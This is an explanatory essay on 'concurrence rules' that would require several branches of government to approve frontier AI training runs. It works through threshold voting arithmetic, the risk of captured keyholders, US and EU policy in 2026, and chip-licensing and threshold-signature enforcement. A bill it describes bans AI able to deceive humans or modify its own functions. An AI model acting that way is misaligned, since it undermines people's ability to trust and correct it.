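# Requiring several branches of government to agree before a frontier AI model is trained

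## What is being proposed, and who decides today?

A concurrence rule for frontier artificial intelligence (AI) is a legal requirement that several branches or bodies agree before a developer may train one of the most capable models of its time. The bodies whose approval counts, called keyholders, could include an executive agency, a court, a legislative body and an independent auditor. The decision is divided because a single office with the power to permit or forbid the largest training runs could abuse it, by approving a run for its own ends or by stopping a rival's. No country has such a rule. The idea comes from a tentative proposal that takes up a few paragraphs of a long 2024 report on computing power.

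### Why a government would count chips

Modern AI models are neural networks, which are very large collections of adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, a developer runs vast amounts of text, images or other data through it while computers repeatedly adjust the weights until the network performs well. Training is the expensive part, and afterwards the developer can copy the weights at almost no cost and run the model on much less hardware.

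Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialized chips in large data centers, that developers use to train and run models. A frontier training run uses enough compute to produce a model that is among the most capable of its time. Engineers measure the size of a run by counting its operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a report by nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, explains why compute is easier to govern than the other two technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm while its owner keeps the original, so regulators have difficulty restricting access to either. Chips are physical objects that a seller or a government can withhold. A frontier training run needs thousands of them,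 typically in one data center that draws a great deal of power, which makes the run hard to hide. Inspectors can measure how much computing the chips did. Only a few companies design the chips, fabricate them or make the lithography machines that fabrication requires, so a government has few firms to deal with.

To estimate training costs, Sastry and colleagues took Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of early 2024 with a peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second. They assumed that training achieves 30% of that speed and priced the chip at about $5.60 an hour. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, they used an estimate of 2 × 10^25 operations, which works out to about 19 million chip-hours and roughly $105 million. A run of 10^26 operations, the level at which President Biden's 2023 executive order (since revoked) required developers to report, needs five times as much computing. That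 is about 94 million chip-hours, or 50,000 chips running day and night for eleven weeks. Sastry and colleagues say that this larger run would cost "no less than $100 million", which is true, but their own inputs put the cost above $500 million. Newer chips do the same work faster and for less, but a run this large still has to be planned and is beyond what any individual does.

The same authors estimate that about one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 was a data-center AI chip. A permit system that covered only large clusters of these chips would leave almost all computing unaffected.

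Compute is still an imperfect measure of danger. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10^23 operations, less than a thousandth of the 10^26 threshold. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given capability each year, and developers may learn to spread one run over several smaller data centers. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still come from the few developers who can spend the most, as long as more compute keeps producing more capability. That seems right, but a permit system could govern only who reaches the frontier first and on what conditions. It could not stop others from gaining a particular capability for long. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly, which is why Sastry and colleagues want regulators to review theirs at least once a year.

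### Authorizing a run and blocking one

An office that issues permits can authorize a training run by agreeing to it, or block one by refusing or never answering. When there is only one office, it holds both powers, and the difference between them hardly matters.

If three keyholders must all sign before a training run, any one of them can block it, but none can authorize it alone. If one signature is enough, any keyholder can authorize the run and the other two cannot stop it. Requiring more signatures therefore makes the power to authorize runs harder to abuse and the power to block them easier to abuse. A rule that guards against both abuses has to require more than one signature but fewer than all three.

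Abuse of the power to authorize training would be easy to miss, because all that happens is that a run takes place. A president's appointees might approve a model for the security services that no outsider has examined, or let a friendly company start before it has finished its safety work. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026) bears on the first case. Its author, Cullen O'Keefe, is a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI who also co-wrote the compute report. He argues that soldiers and civil servants are themselves a check on a president, because they have their own duty to obey the law and can go to prison for breaking it. An AI system built for obedience would have no such reason to refuse an order, and a single system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy. O'Keefe discusses how the executive uses AI, not who should permit training. But if he is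 right, it matters a good deal who can order the training of such a system without asking anyone.

An agency could abuse its power to block training without refusing an application. A lead at the frontier may last only months, so the agency could delay its decision until a favored firm caught up. It could also offer approval in exchange for something unrelated to safety, such as a company's agreement to drop its objections to a government contract.

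These cases are hypothetical, but a dispute in 2026 came close to the second. The US Department of Defense designated Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a supply-chain risk during an argument over which military and intelligence uses of AI the law should allow. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court for Northern California granted the company a preliminary injunction, which protects it while the case continues. The designation did not concern a training run, but an executive department had used a security power against a developer with which it was in dispute, and a judge from another branch had to intervene.

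### Votes and vetoes over compute

Sastry and colleagues describe what they call multiparty control as one of four ways to enforce rules through compute. They imagine a "start switch" for the largest computing jobs and suggest allocating control of it through digital "votes" and "vetoes", either among several parties or to a third party that governs the process. The aim is closer scrutiny of the riskiest jobs, which include large-scale use of finished models as well as training.

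One proposal would build the agreement requirement into the hardware. Chips would begin a job only after every party had signed it cryptographically, using a multisignature scheme, in which a message is valid only when a set number of parties have signed it. In a domestic system, control rights could be held by government regulators, independent auditors or an international body, and the proposal says these holders would need incentives to judge the risk of a run accurately. It cites as precedent the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that requires more than one authorized person to open.

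In the version the paper sketches, all parties must sign, which gives each of them a veto. The paper describes two views of this arrangement. On one, it spreads power, because no single actor can take a step with huge effects on everyone else. On the other, it places "enormous power in the hands of every party that has the right to veto" a technical advance. The paper points to other fields in which well-meant efforts to give many stakeholders a veto have blocked useful projects, including projects that served the very goals behind the vetoes. It offers no voting rule that would solve this problem, leaving it to the details of the policy.

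Their second worry is that adding keyholders creates more ways for secrets to leak. Keyholders need to know something about a training run to judge it, but the details are commercial secrets that some AI companies share with only a few of their own employees. Sastry and colleagues suggest limiting very carefully what keyholders see. They also mention zero-knowledge proofs as a subject for further research. These are a cryptographic method for showing that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it.

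Some of the risks that the report raises about compute controls in general also apply here. An attacker who gained control of a remote off-switch could disable a country's computing infrastructure. Companies might gain control of the regulator's decisions. Centralized control over important resources also has a bad record, which includes the suppression of dissent. The report presents multiparty control as speculative and possibly justified only in extreme scenarios, and its authors say they disagree about which of their mechanisms would be desirable.

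The suggested key holders do not include courts or legislatures. The report does recommend judicial review as a safeguard against a regulator that misuses compute controls, alongside inspectors general, whistleblower protection and public reports. But a reviewing court acts only after someone has made a decision and brought a complaint, whereas a court that held a key would have to approve training before it could begin.

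Requiring constitutional branches to agree goes further than what Sastry and colleagues proposed, in order to guard against capture. If training needs approval from both a regulator and an auditor, but the regulator licenses the auditor and the president can dismiss the head of the regulator, the president may be able to control both decisions. Judges and legislators owe their positions to someone else or hold them on different terms, though how independent they are depends on the constitution. Involving them would also give a say to people who know less about AI than a specialist regulator does, and more people would need access to secret information.

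### Who can stop a run in late 2026

For the most part, the developer decides today whether to train a frontier AI model. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, announcing a bill on 3 September 2026, noted that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to halt or pause development if their technology advanced beyond their ability to keep it safe, and said that none of them had taken meaningful steps to honor this. A company can rewrite such a promise whenever it likes. Semafor reported in February 2026, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards.

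The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has the strongest public power. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to carry "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model, and ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026 it has been able to back these requests with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

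The EU AI Act regulates models on the European market and exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches it. The Commission may therefore learn of a training run while it is in progress, but the run does not need its permission. When the Commission does act, it needs no other body's agreement. A panel of scientists can alert it to a risk, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine afterwards.

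The United States relies on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a process through which frontier developers may share models with the government before public release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is not legally enforceable. The external auditor would be a keyholder only if a training run could not proceed without its approval.

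The most far-reaching bill before Congress would replace this with mandatory federal review. Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would have to submit plans to the department before developing a model and get its final approval before releasing the model to the public. The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

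Individuals could face penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty," which MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

One department would hold nearly all of this power. It would write the rules, receive the plans, approve the models, watch them for dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of scientists would advise it, but the board's agreement would not be required. The short summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office gives courts and Congress no role in approvals, though courts could presumably review the department's decisions afterwards, as they do with other agencies. The department would be run by a cabinet secretary, who answers to the president, so in practice the White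 House would hold the power both to authorize training and to block it. The pause would end only when the department had finished its rules, so a president could block every run by leaving the department unfinished.

The sponsors' summary does not mention a compute threshold either. It defines superintelligence, which the bill would forbid, by what the AI can do, and the sponsors have already changed that definition. Their 3 September summary defined superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their 23 September release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defined it as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. A determined official could have applied the first definition to products already on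 sale. Under either definition, the department would have to predict a model's capabilities before training, because nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. Operations can be counted in advance, so a compute threshold would leave far less to the department's discretion.

The objections Roll Call reported were about other things. Some in the technology industry resist a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement, and the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but asked for a more measured approach. The Associated Press, in a report that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave the bill little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress. If it has not passed when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce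 it in the next one.

An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, does use a compute threshold. Developers who start a training run above 10^26 operations would have to take part in a federal evaluation program, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, an entry on a bill-tracking site. The bill's text, as Congress.wiki reproduces it, gives the Secretary of Energy 360 days to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight, and requires the program to develop options that include "potential nationalization". Congress would therefore have a say in how the system is designed, but would not decide whether a particular run goes ahead.

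*Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Trahan's office, lists "independent verification organization" among the terms that this draft federal framework for frontier AI would define in law.

O'Keefe's proposal comes closest to a two-branch rule, and it applies to the government's own use of AI. Congress would name "Protected Use Cases", such as criminal investigation, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployment, and prohibit AI in them by default. To use a system there, the president would send Congress a detailed proposal, which Congress could amend and would have to approve by passing an ordinary law. That requires both houses and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

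O'Keefe concedes that Congress is gridlocked and short of expertise, but argues that automating the executive branch without closer congressional oversight would be worse. He would give Congress its own technical office so that it does not have to rely on what executive agencies tell it. His rule would not cover training, however. He wants Congress to approve testing and development in advance, arguing that agencies must be free to build a specific system before they can submit it for approval.

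## How many branches should have to agree?

Suppose that each frontier training run needs approval from at least k of n keyholders, which is called a k-of-n threshold rule. If no keyholder may authorize a run alone, k must be at least 2. If no keyholder may block a run alone, the approvals of the other n−1 must be enough, so k can be at most n−1. Two keyholders cannot satisfy both conditions, because k would have to be at least 2 and at most 1. Three is the minimum, and the only rule that works with three is 2-of-3.

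If every keyholder must sign, as in the version Sastry and colleagues sketched, each one has a veto no matter how many there are. With four keyholders, requiring two or three signatures would give no single keyholder a veto. If only two signatures were required, two keyholders could authorize a training run over the objections of the other two, so requiring three is more cautious.

### What each keyholder could judge

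One can only infer what an agency, an auditor, a court or a legislature would contribute from the work it does now.

An executive agency could judge technical risk because it can hire people who know how to test models and can compare the plans of competing developers. Before training, though, the agency would be assessing a forecast based on how capable the developer's last model was, how much more compute the new run will use, how well the data center is guarded, and at what point the developer has promised to stop.

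An auditor could check whether the developer is telling the truth. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), treats whether a developer follows its published safety plan as a technical question, which accredited private firms could eventually help government examiners answer. It treats whether the plan is good enough as a policy judgment, which ARI would never delegate. ARI says no healthy market in such firms exists yet. If one emerges, developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, no firm could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and firms would rotate among developers.

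A court could judge whether an application to train a model meets the conditions in the statute and whether the evidence supports it. But judges are used to weighing evidence that two opposing sides have tested, and an application has only one side unless someone has the job of arguing against it. Legal training also does not help a judge decide whether a lawful risk is worth taking.

A legislature should answer that last question, because the public bears the risk and can vote its representatives out. But legislators know the least about the technology, as O'Keefe concedes about Congress, and they would have to decide about particular companies, some of which may employ their constituents or fund their campaigns.

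A threshold rule counts every approval equally, which fits badly with a system where each body answers a different question. Under a 3-of-4 rule, a run could go ahead even if the auditor refused because the developer had falsified its security tests. If only one body can answer each question, a run should need all four approvals, which gives each body a veto again. It would probably be better for all four to read the auditor's findings and the agency's assessment, then vote on the same question of whether the run should go ahead under the statute. Anyone who thought the result unlawful could still sue. But bodies that read the same documents will tend to make the same mistakes.

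### Honest mistakes

The figures in this example are invented, since nobody has measured how often a regulator or a judge misjudges a training run. Each keyholder has a 0.2 probability of approving a dangerous run and a 0.1 probability of refusing a safe one. Their mistakes are independent, so one keyholder's error doesn't make another's more likely.

Under a 2-of-3 rule, a dangerous run goes ahead if at least two keyholders mistakenly approve it. There are three possible pairs, so the probability that exactly two do is 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.096. The probability that all three do is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, for a total of 0.104. The keyholders stop a safe run if at least two refuse it, which has probability 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.028.

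Under a 3-of-3 rule, a run goes ahead only if all three branches approve it. The probability that all three wrongly approve a dangerous run is 0.008. They all approve a safe run with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the probability that at least one branch blocks it is 0.271.

Suppose three of four keyholders must approve a training run, and each independently approves an unsafe run with probability 0.2 and refuses a safe one with probability 0.1. Exactly three keyholders approve an unsafe run with probability 4 × 0.2^3 × 0.8 = 0.0256, and all four do with probability 0.2^4 = 0.0016, so the total probability of wrong approval is about 0.027. A safe run goes ahead if all four approve (0.9^4 = 0.6561) or exactly one refuses (4 × 0.1 × 0.9^3 = 0.2916), so the probability of wrong refusal is about 0.052.

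| Rule | Probability of approving a dangerous run | Probability of refusing a safe run |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.104 | 0.028 |
| 3-of-4 | 0.027 | 0.052 |
| 3-of-3 | 0.008 | 0.271 |

Requiring 2 of 3 or 3 of 4 branches to agree lets through fewer dangerous training runs and blocks fewer safe ones than relying on a single keyholder. Requiring unanimity lets through the fewest dangerous runs, but it blocks more than a quarter of the safe ones.

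In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of arranging people who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough. If each person's error rates are the same in both, a polyarchy accepts more of the good projects and more of the bad ones. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), also by Sah and Stiglitz, allowed any threshold in between, which is the k-of-n rule.

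The best threshold depends on how common bad projects are and how much damage they do. The formula multiplies the share of projects that are bad by the loss from one of them, then divides this by the share that are good times the gain from one of them. With the invented error rates, 3-of-3 does better than 2-of-3 once this ratio passes about 2.5. If a dangerous training run does a hundred times as much harm as a safe one does good, the ratio is about 2.0 when 2 applications in 100 are dangerous, so 2-of-3 is better. When 3 in 100 are dangerous, the ratio is about 3.1 and 3-of-3 is better. A 3-of-4 rule does better than both for any ratio between about 0.3 and 11, which is a good reason to add a fourth keyholder.

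Anyone who thinks a single bad run could be catastrophic will put the ratio far above 11, and unanimity is then the best rule under the formula. So the case against giving everyone a veto has to rest on keyholders who abuse it, not on honest mistakes. Sah and Stiglitz leave out such keyholders by assuming that all members want the same thing and differ only in what they notice. On that assumption, members who approve good projects more than half the time and bad ones less than half the time do best to vote as they see it, whatever the threshold. A keyholder who wants something else might sell a signature instead.

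The error rates may also change with the rule. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985), the discussion-paper version of the first article, lets the screeners choose how strict to be. Screeners in a hierarchy choose a lower standard because they know that someone else will check every project they pass. Keyholders might relax in the same way. If having two colleagues led each keyholder to approve 29% of dangerous runs instead of 20%, a 2-of-3 rule would approve slightly more dangerous runs than one careful keyholder would.

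Shared evidence is a bigger problem for this calculation. Suppose one dangerous run in ten has a flaw that the standard safety tests cannot detect, so every keyholder approves it. On the other nine, the keyholders make mistakes independently, at a rate that keeps each one's overall error rate at 0.2. The probability that a dangerous run gets through rises from 0.104 to about 0.131 under a 2-of-3 rule, and from 0.008 to about 0.101 under 3-of-3. Requiring more signatures cannot bring it below 0.1, so a second, independent set of tests would help more than another signature.

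Keyholders could review an application at the same time, which is faster, or one after another, so that fewer of them see it. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the third keyholder has to see the application only when the first two disagree, which happens for 18% of safe runs and 32% of dangerous ones with the invented rates. Reviewing in sequence would ease the worry about leaked secrets that Sastry and colleagues raised, but the first two keyholders would decide most cases, and whoever set the order would have some influence over the outcome.

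### Captured keyholders

Keyholders controlled by the same person are not independent at all. If a run needs approval from k of n keyholders, someone who controls at least k of them can authorize it alone. Someone who controls at least n−k+1 can block it, because fewer than k are left to approve.

| Rule | Keyholders one must control to authorize alone | Keyholders one must control to block alone |
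|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3-of-4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 |

The two numbers always add up to n+1. With a fixed number of keyholders, raising the threshold by one signature therefore makes one abuse harder by one keyholder and the other easier by one. Making both harder requires more keyholders. To withstand both abuses when any two keyholders are captured, a rule needs at least five keyholders, and with five the threshold must be three.

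The protection depends on how many keyholders are independent of each other, which may be fewer than the statute lists. Suppose an agency, an auditor and a court each hold a key, and any two can authorize a training run. If the president controls the agency and, through it, the auditor that it accredits, the president has two keys and can authorize or block any run, however the court votes. The arrangement is then no better than the single office it replaced. In ARI's blueprint too, accreditation rests with the government alone.

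Adding a legislative body and requiring three of four keys helps prevent the president from abusing the power to authorize training runs, since the legislature or the court must now agree. The president can still block a run with two keys. If the president's party controls the legislature and follows the president's lead, the president again has enough keys to authorize a run.

Adding a fifth keyholder chosen by the opposition party does not stop a president who controls the agency, the auditor and the legislative majority. Under 3-of-5, that president still has three keys, enough to authorize or block a run alone. The solution is to make the auditor independent of the agency, for example by letting a court choose it. The president then has only two of the five keys, too few to do either. Even without the fifth keyholder, an independent auditor would stop this president from authorizing a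 run alone under 3-of-4. All of this assumes that the court stays independent, and past self-coups are evidence of which bodies leaders disable first.

### When one party holds the branches

Whether the legislature's agreement is a separate check on training may depend on the last election. James Madison, one of the US Constitution's main drafters, expected ambitious officials to defend their own institution against the others. *Separation of Parties, Not Powers*, a 2006 *Harvard Law Review* article by the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, argues that party loyalty overrides that motive. According to NYU Law Magazine's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, they hold that when one party controls both the presidency and Congress, Congress's interest in its own power is too weak to check the president. One party has controlled both more often than not since 1832.

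In *There is no separation of powers without divided government*, Drutman (2018) argues that members of Congress have good reason to go easy on a president of their own party if their re-election depends on the party's reputation. Only the president runs for office nationally, so the president defines what the party stands for. Drutman's examples of Congress checking a president's abuses begin with Watergate, when Democrats controlled both houses under a Republican president.

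Levinson and Pildes extend the argument to courts. Judges generally uphold what a president does if Congress has authorized it or at least stayed silent. In 2004, for example, the Supreme Court accepted Congress's 2001 authorization of military force as enough to justify military detentions. Levinson and Pildes conclude that strongly independent judicial review "may be possible only when least necessary."

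If they are right, a rule that requires four keyholders to agree could have four independent ones after one election and effectively only one after the next. That would undermine the rule when it was most needed, because a president with a loyal Congress has the most freedom to train a model for partisan ends.

The claim about courts looks too strong. In March 2026, when Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress, Judge Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction against the Department of Defense. One district judge's preliminary order is weak evidence about courts in general, but such orders should be rare under the theory. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who praised the article, also thought it might overstate its thesis in places. He pointed to Arlen Specter, a Republican committee chairman who tried to protect Congress's power against a Republican president. Specter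 had no notable success, so his example supports Levinson and Pildes about as much as it counts against them.

Divided government does not guarantee an effective check either. Elinson, in *The Merits of Faction*, observes that it has become more common while presidential power has continued to grow, which is hard to explain if an opposing party in Congress restrains presidents. In *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, Elinson (2023) argues that scholars who focus on conflict between the parties underestimate conflict within them. Conflict within a party can also weaken a check. Disagreements among House Democrats delayed the opening of an impeachment inquiry against President Trump for many months and limited the charges, according to *party divisions and separation of powers* (2020), a post on the law blog Balkinization.

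A law could address this by specifying who in the legislature must agree. *Beyond Powers and Branches in Separation of Powers Law* makes the general point that a branch is a collection of individuals and smaller institutions with different incentives. Among other reforms for periods of one-party control, Levinson and Pildes proposed giving the minority party oversight tools such as the power to issue subpoenas, which compel people to testify or hand over documents.

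The equivalent here would be a legislative signature that needs both the majority's and the minority's consent. Under a 3-of-4 rule, the minority could withhold that signature, but this would stop a run only if another keyholder also refused. A president who controlled the agency, the auditor and the majority party would have only two signatures, which is enough to block a run but not to authorize one.

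### Going to court to block a run

Under ARI's blueprint, by contrast, nobody has to approve a training run. It covers developers that have started a run of at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would publish safety plans that meet federal minimum standards, and government examiners would check both the plans and whether developers follow them. If that failed to prevent a serious threat, the government could "take action through the courts" to stop a system's development, its use inside the company or its release. Two branches would therefore have to agree to block a run.

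ARI wants courts involved partly because, it says, the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If so, a single branch is already blocking releases.

Sah and Stiglitz's discussion paper shows that this kind of rule, under which a project goes ahead unless both of two bodies object, is equivalent to requiring only one approval. With the invented error rates, a dangerous run would get past an agency and a court with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, and they would stop a safe one with probability only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. By the 1988 formula, and again assuming that a dangerous run does a hundred times as much harm as a safe one does good, this rule beats 2-of-3 only if fewer than about 7 applications in 10,000 are dangerous. In the real arrangement, unlike in the model, the court hears only the cases that the agency brings.

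That difference matters most if someone captures the agency. They could not stop a rival's run for long without convincing a judge, but they could let a favored run proceed by never going to court, and no judge would get the chance to object. Under the blueprint, whistleblowers are protected, safety plans are public and developers must report incidents, so the public might find out. States could also pass stricter laws. Still, the blueprint protects much better against a government that wants to stop a rival than against one that wants a dangerous model for itself.

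The agency could also block a run alone for a short time. Senior officials could issue an emergency order that takes effect immediately and lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. If it does, the order stays in force while the court decides, up to a fixed limit, and the court may uphold it only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI also wants a developer to stop work while the adequacy of a safety measure is in dispute. If the agency can both raise such a dispute and delay settling it, then in practice it can block a run without any court review.

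Congress would not vote on individual training runs, but the system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. If Congress could not agree to renew it, all federal control over training would end.

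## How could a joint decision bind a data center?

Suppose a law requires two of three keyholders (an agency, an auditor and a court) to approve any training run above a certain size. A developer could still ignore the law and run its chips without approval. Officials could stop the developer with ordinary legal powers, or chipmakers could build chips that do not work without signatures from two keyholders.

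### Permits, cloud providers and inspectors

Legal enforcement needs no new technology. The law would make it an offense to train above the threshold without a permit from the keyholders. It would also bar cloud providers, which rent out computing power, from supplying chips for a large run until the customer shows a permit. Providers already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. They could alert the keyholders as a customer's total approached the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

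*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing AI through hardware on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It rates both refusal of service by cloud providers and physical inspection of data centers as "currently deployable".

A developer that owns its data center has no provider to turn it away. The law would then depend on the developer's own reports and on inspections, which take a lot of labor and cannot be continuous. Ansari notes that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on self-reported compute figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check those figures. Employees could also report violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at RAND, lists whistleblower programs among the checks that governments could set up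 soonest. How well these programs work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

The main weakness of this approach for a concurrence rule is that the executive would do nearly all the enforcing. Inspectors work for an agency, and both prosecutors and the marshals who carry out federal court orders work for the Justice Department. If the president wanted an unapproved run to go ahead, the court and the auditor could withhold their signatures, but nobody would have to enforce their refusal.

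Enforcement of chip export controls depends heavily on what officials choose to pursue. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that this lasted until Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. It restricted exports to Megaspeed only on 23 November 2026, after the company's dealings had become a scandal. Even if the department did nothing wrong, the executive branch decided when to act.

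A duty that rests on an executive order is weak because a later president can revoke it. President Biden's 2023 order called for cloud providers to verify their foreign customers and report large training runs by them, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A rule requiring several branches to agree would need a statute that lets the other branches sue when the executive does not enforce it.

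### Chips that need a license

A chip license is a signed digital message without which a chip stops or slows down. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes how to add such licenses to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip's basic operation. The scheme is called offline licensing because the chip needs no live connection to a regulator. Petrie designed it for export controls, but it can be adapted to a concurrence rule.

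The developer first applies to all three keyholders. In Petrie's design, it could do this through a web portal or even by email. The application would list the identification numbers of the chips and could include their owner, location and purpose. For a frontier run, it would also need the planned number of operations, the developer's safety plan and the test results from its previous model. A computer reduces the file to a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single character, so the keyholders can be sure they are approving the same document.

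Each keyholder that approves signs the hash with its private key, a secret number. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. The approval then has to be turned into a license for each chip. In Petrie's design, each license contains the chip's identification number, its own serial number, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks by which a chip times its work.

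When a license arrives, the chip checks that the identification number on it matches its own, that it has not used the license before, that the allowance is a sensible number and that the signatures are genuine. It then adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and checks for a new license. The example license in Petrie's paper allows 10^15 cycles, which would last almost eight days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second. An eleven-week run on 50,000 chips would need about ten licenses per chip, or half a million in total.

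The keyholders can stop a run by not renewing its licenses, without sending any command. With shorter licenses, the run stops sooner, but the keyholders have to sign more often.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes moving the checks from firmware into the chip's circuits. Thousands of small "security blocks" would each control an essential operation. A block generates a random number, the authorizer signs it, and the signature lets the block work until its allowance runs out. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100.

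This design would require too many licenses for officials to sign by hand. One of Petrie's calculations assumes a thousand blocks per chip and two licenses per block per day, or 100 million licenses a day for a 50,000-chip run. Each keyholder would instead decide once, and a machine would sign on its behalf until the approval expired or the keyholder withdrew it. A joint decision would therefore bind the data center only if those machines reliably followed the keyholders' votes.

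The third design can enforce more specific rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a second processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, where it could monitor everything that goes in or out. This "guarantee processor" could require a license only for computations above a certain size. The chip's owner or a group of states acting jointly could set the rules, and the devices could require several states to approve a large training run. The mechanism doesn't depend on the approvers being states, so in principle they could be branches of one government.

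### Two signatures out of three

In the simplest multisignature scheme, each of the three keyholders has its own private key. The chip stores the three matching public keys and works only if a license carries at least two valid signatures. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests a similar scheme, in which each license needs signatures from several regulators or from a fraction of them, such as two-thirds. He wanted to prevent a thief who stole one regulator's key from issuing licenses, but the scheme would also stop a regulator from issuing them alone.

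A threshold signature achieves the same result with a single public key, whose private key nobody holds in full. Suppose the private key is 7 (real ones have nearly 80 digits). A straight line that starts at 7 and rises by 3 at each step reaches 10 after one step, 13 after two and 16 after three. The agency receives 10, the auditor 13 and the court 16. Any two of these points are enough to work out the line and its starting number, 7. One point alone doesn't narrow down the key, because a line through it could start at any number.

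The keyholders can sign without reassembling the private key, 7. In one common type of scheme, the signature is a one-time random number plus the hash times the private key. Suppose the license's hash is 5 and the random number is 4. The keyholders split the random number along a second line that rises by 1 at each step, so the agency, auditor and court hold 5, 6 and 7. Each adds its share of the random number to the hash times its share of the key. The agency gets 5 + 5 × 10 = 55 and the auditor gets 6 + 5 × 13 = 71. Combining these gives 2 × 55 − 71 = 39, the same signature the whole key would produce, 4 + 5 × 7. The court gets 7 + 5 × 16 = 87, and combining its result with the agency's also gives (3 × 55 − 87) / 2 = 39. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a very large prime number, which keeps the partial results from revealing the key. The signature method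 in Petrie's 2025 design can also be split, but the signers have to exchange more messages.

A multisignature shows who signed, while an ordinary threshold signature looks the same whichever two keyholders produced it. The public ought to know which branches approved a run, so multisignatures seem better suited to a concurrence rule unless the keyholders also publish their votes. With threshold signatures, though, the keyholders could issue new shares if Congress replaced the auditor, without changing anything on the chips. They would have to trust one another to destroy the old shares.

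Either method can also split one branch's key. If a legislative signature needs the consent of both the majority and the minority, each party can hold half of the legislature's key, so neither can sign alone.

### How ready the technology is

Ansari rates joint cryptographic control of training runs "speculative", the lowest of four ratings, meaning that it is a concept without a clear path to implementation. No prototype exists. Open questions include how to manage the keys, what to do when a signatory does not respond, how to choose the signatories, and how much delay signing would add.

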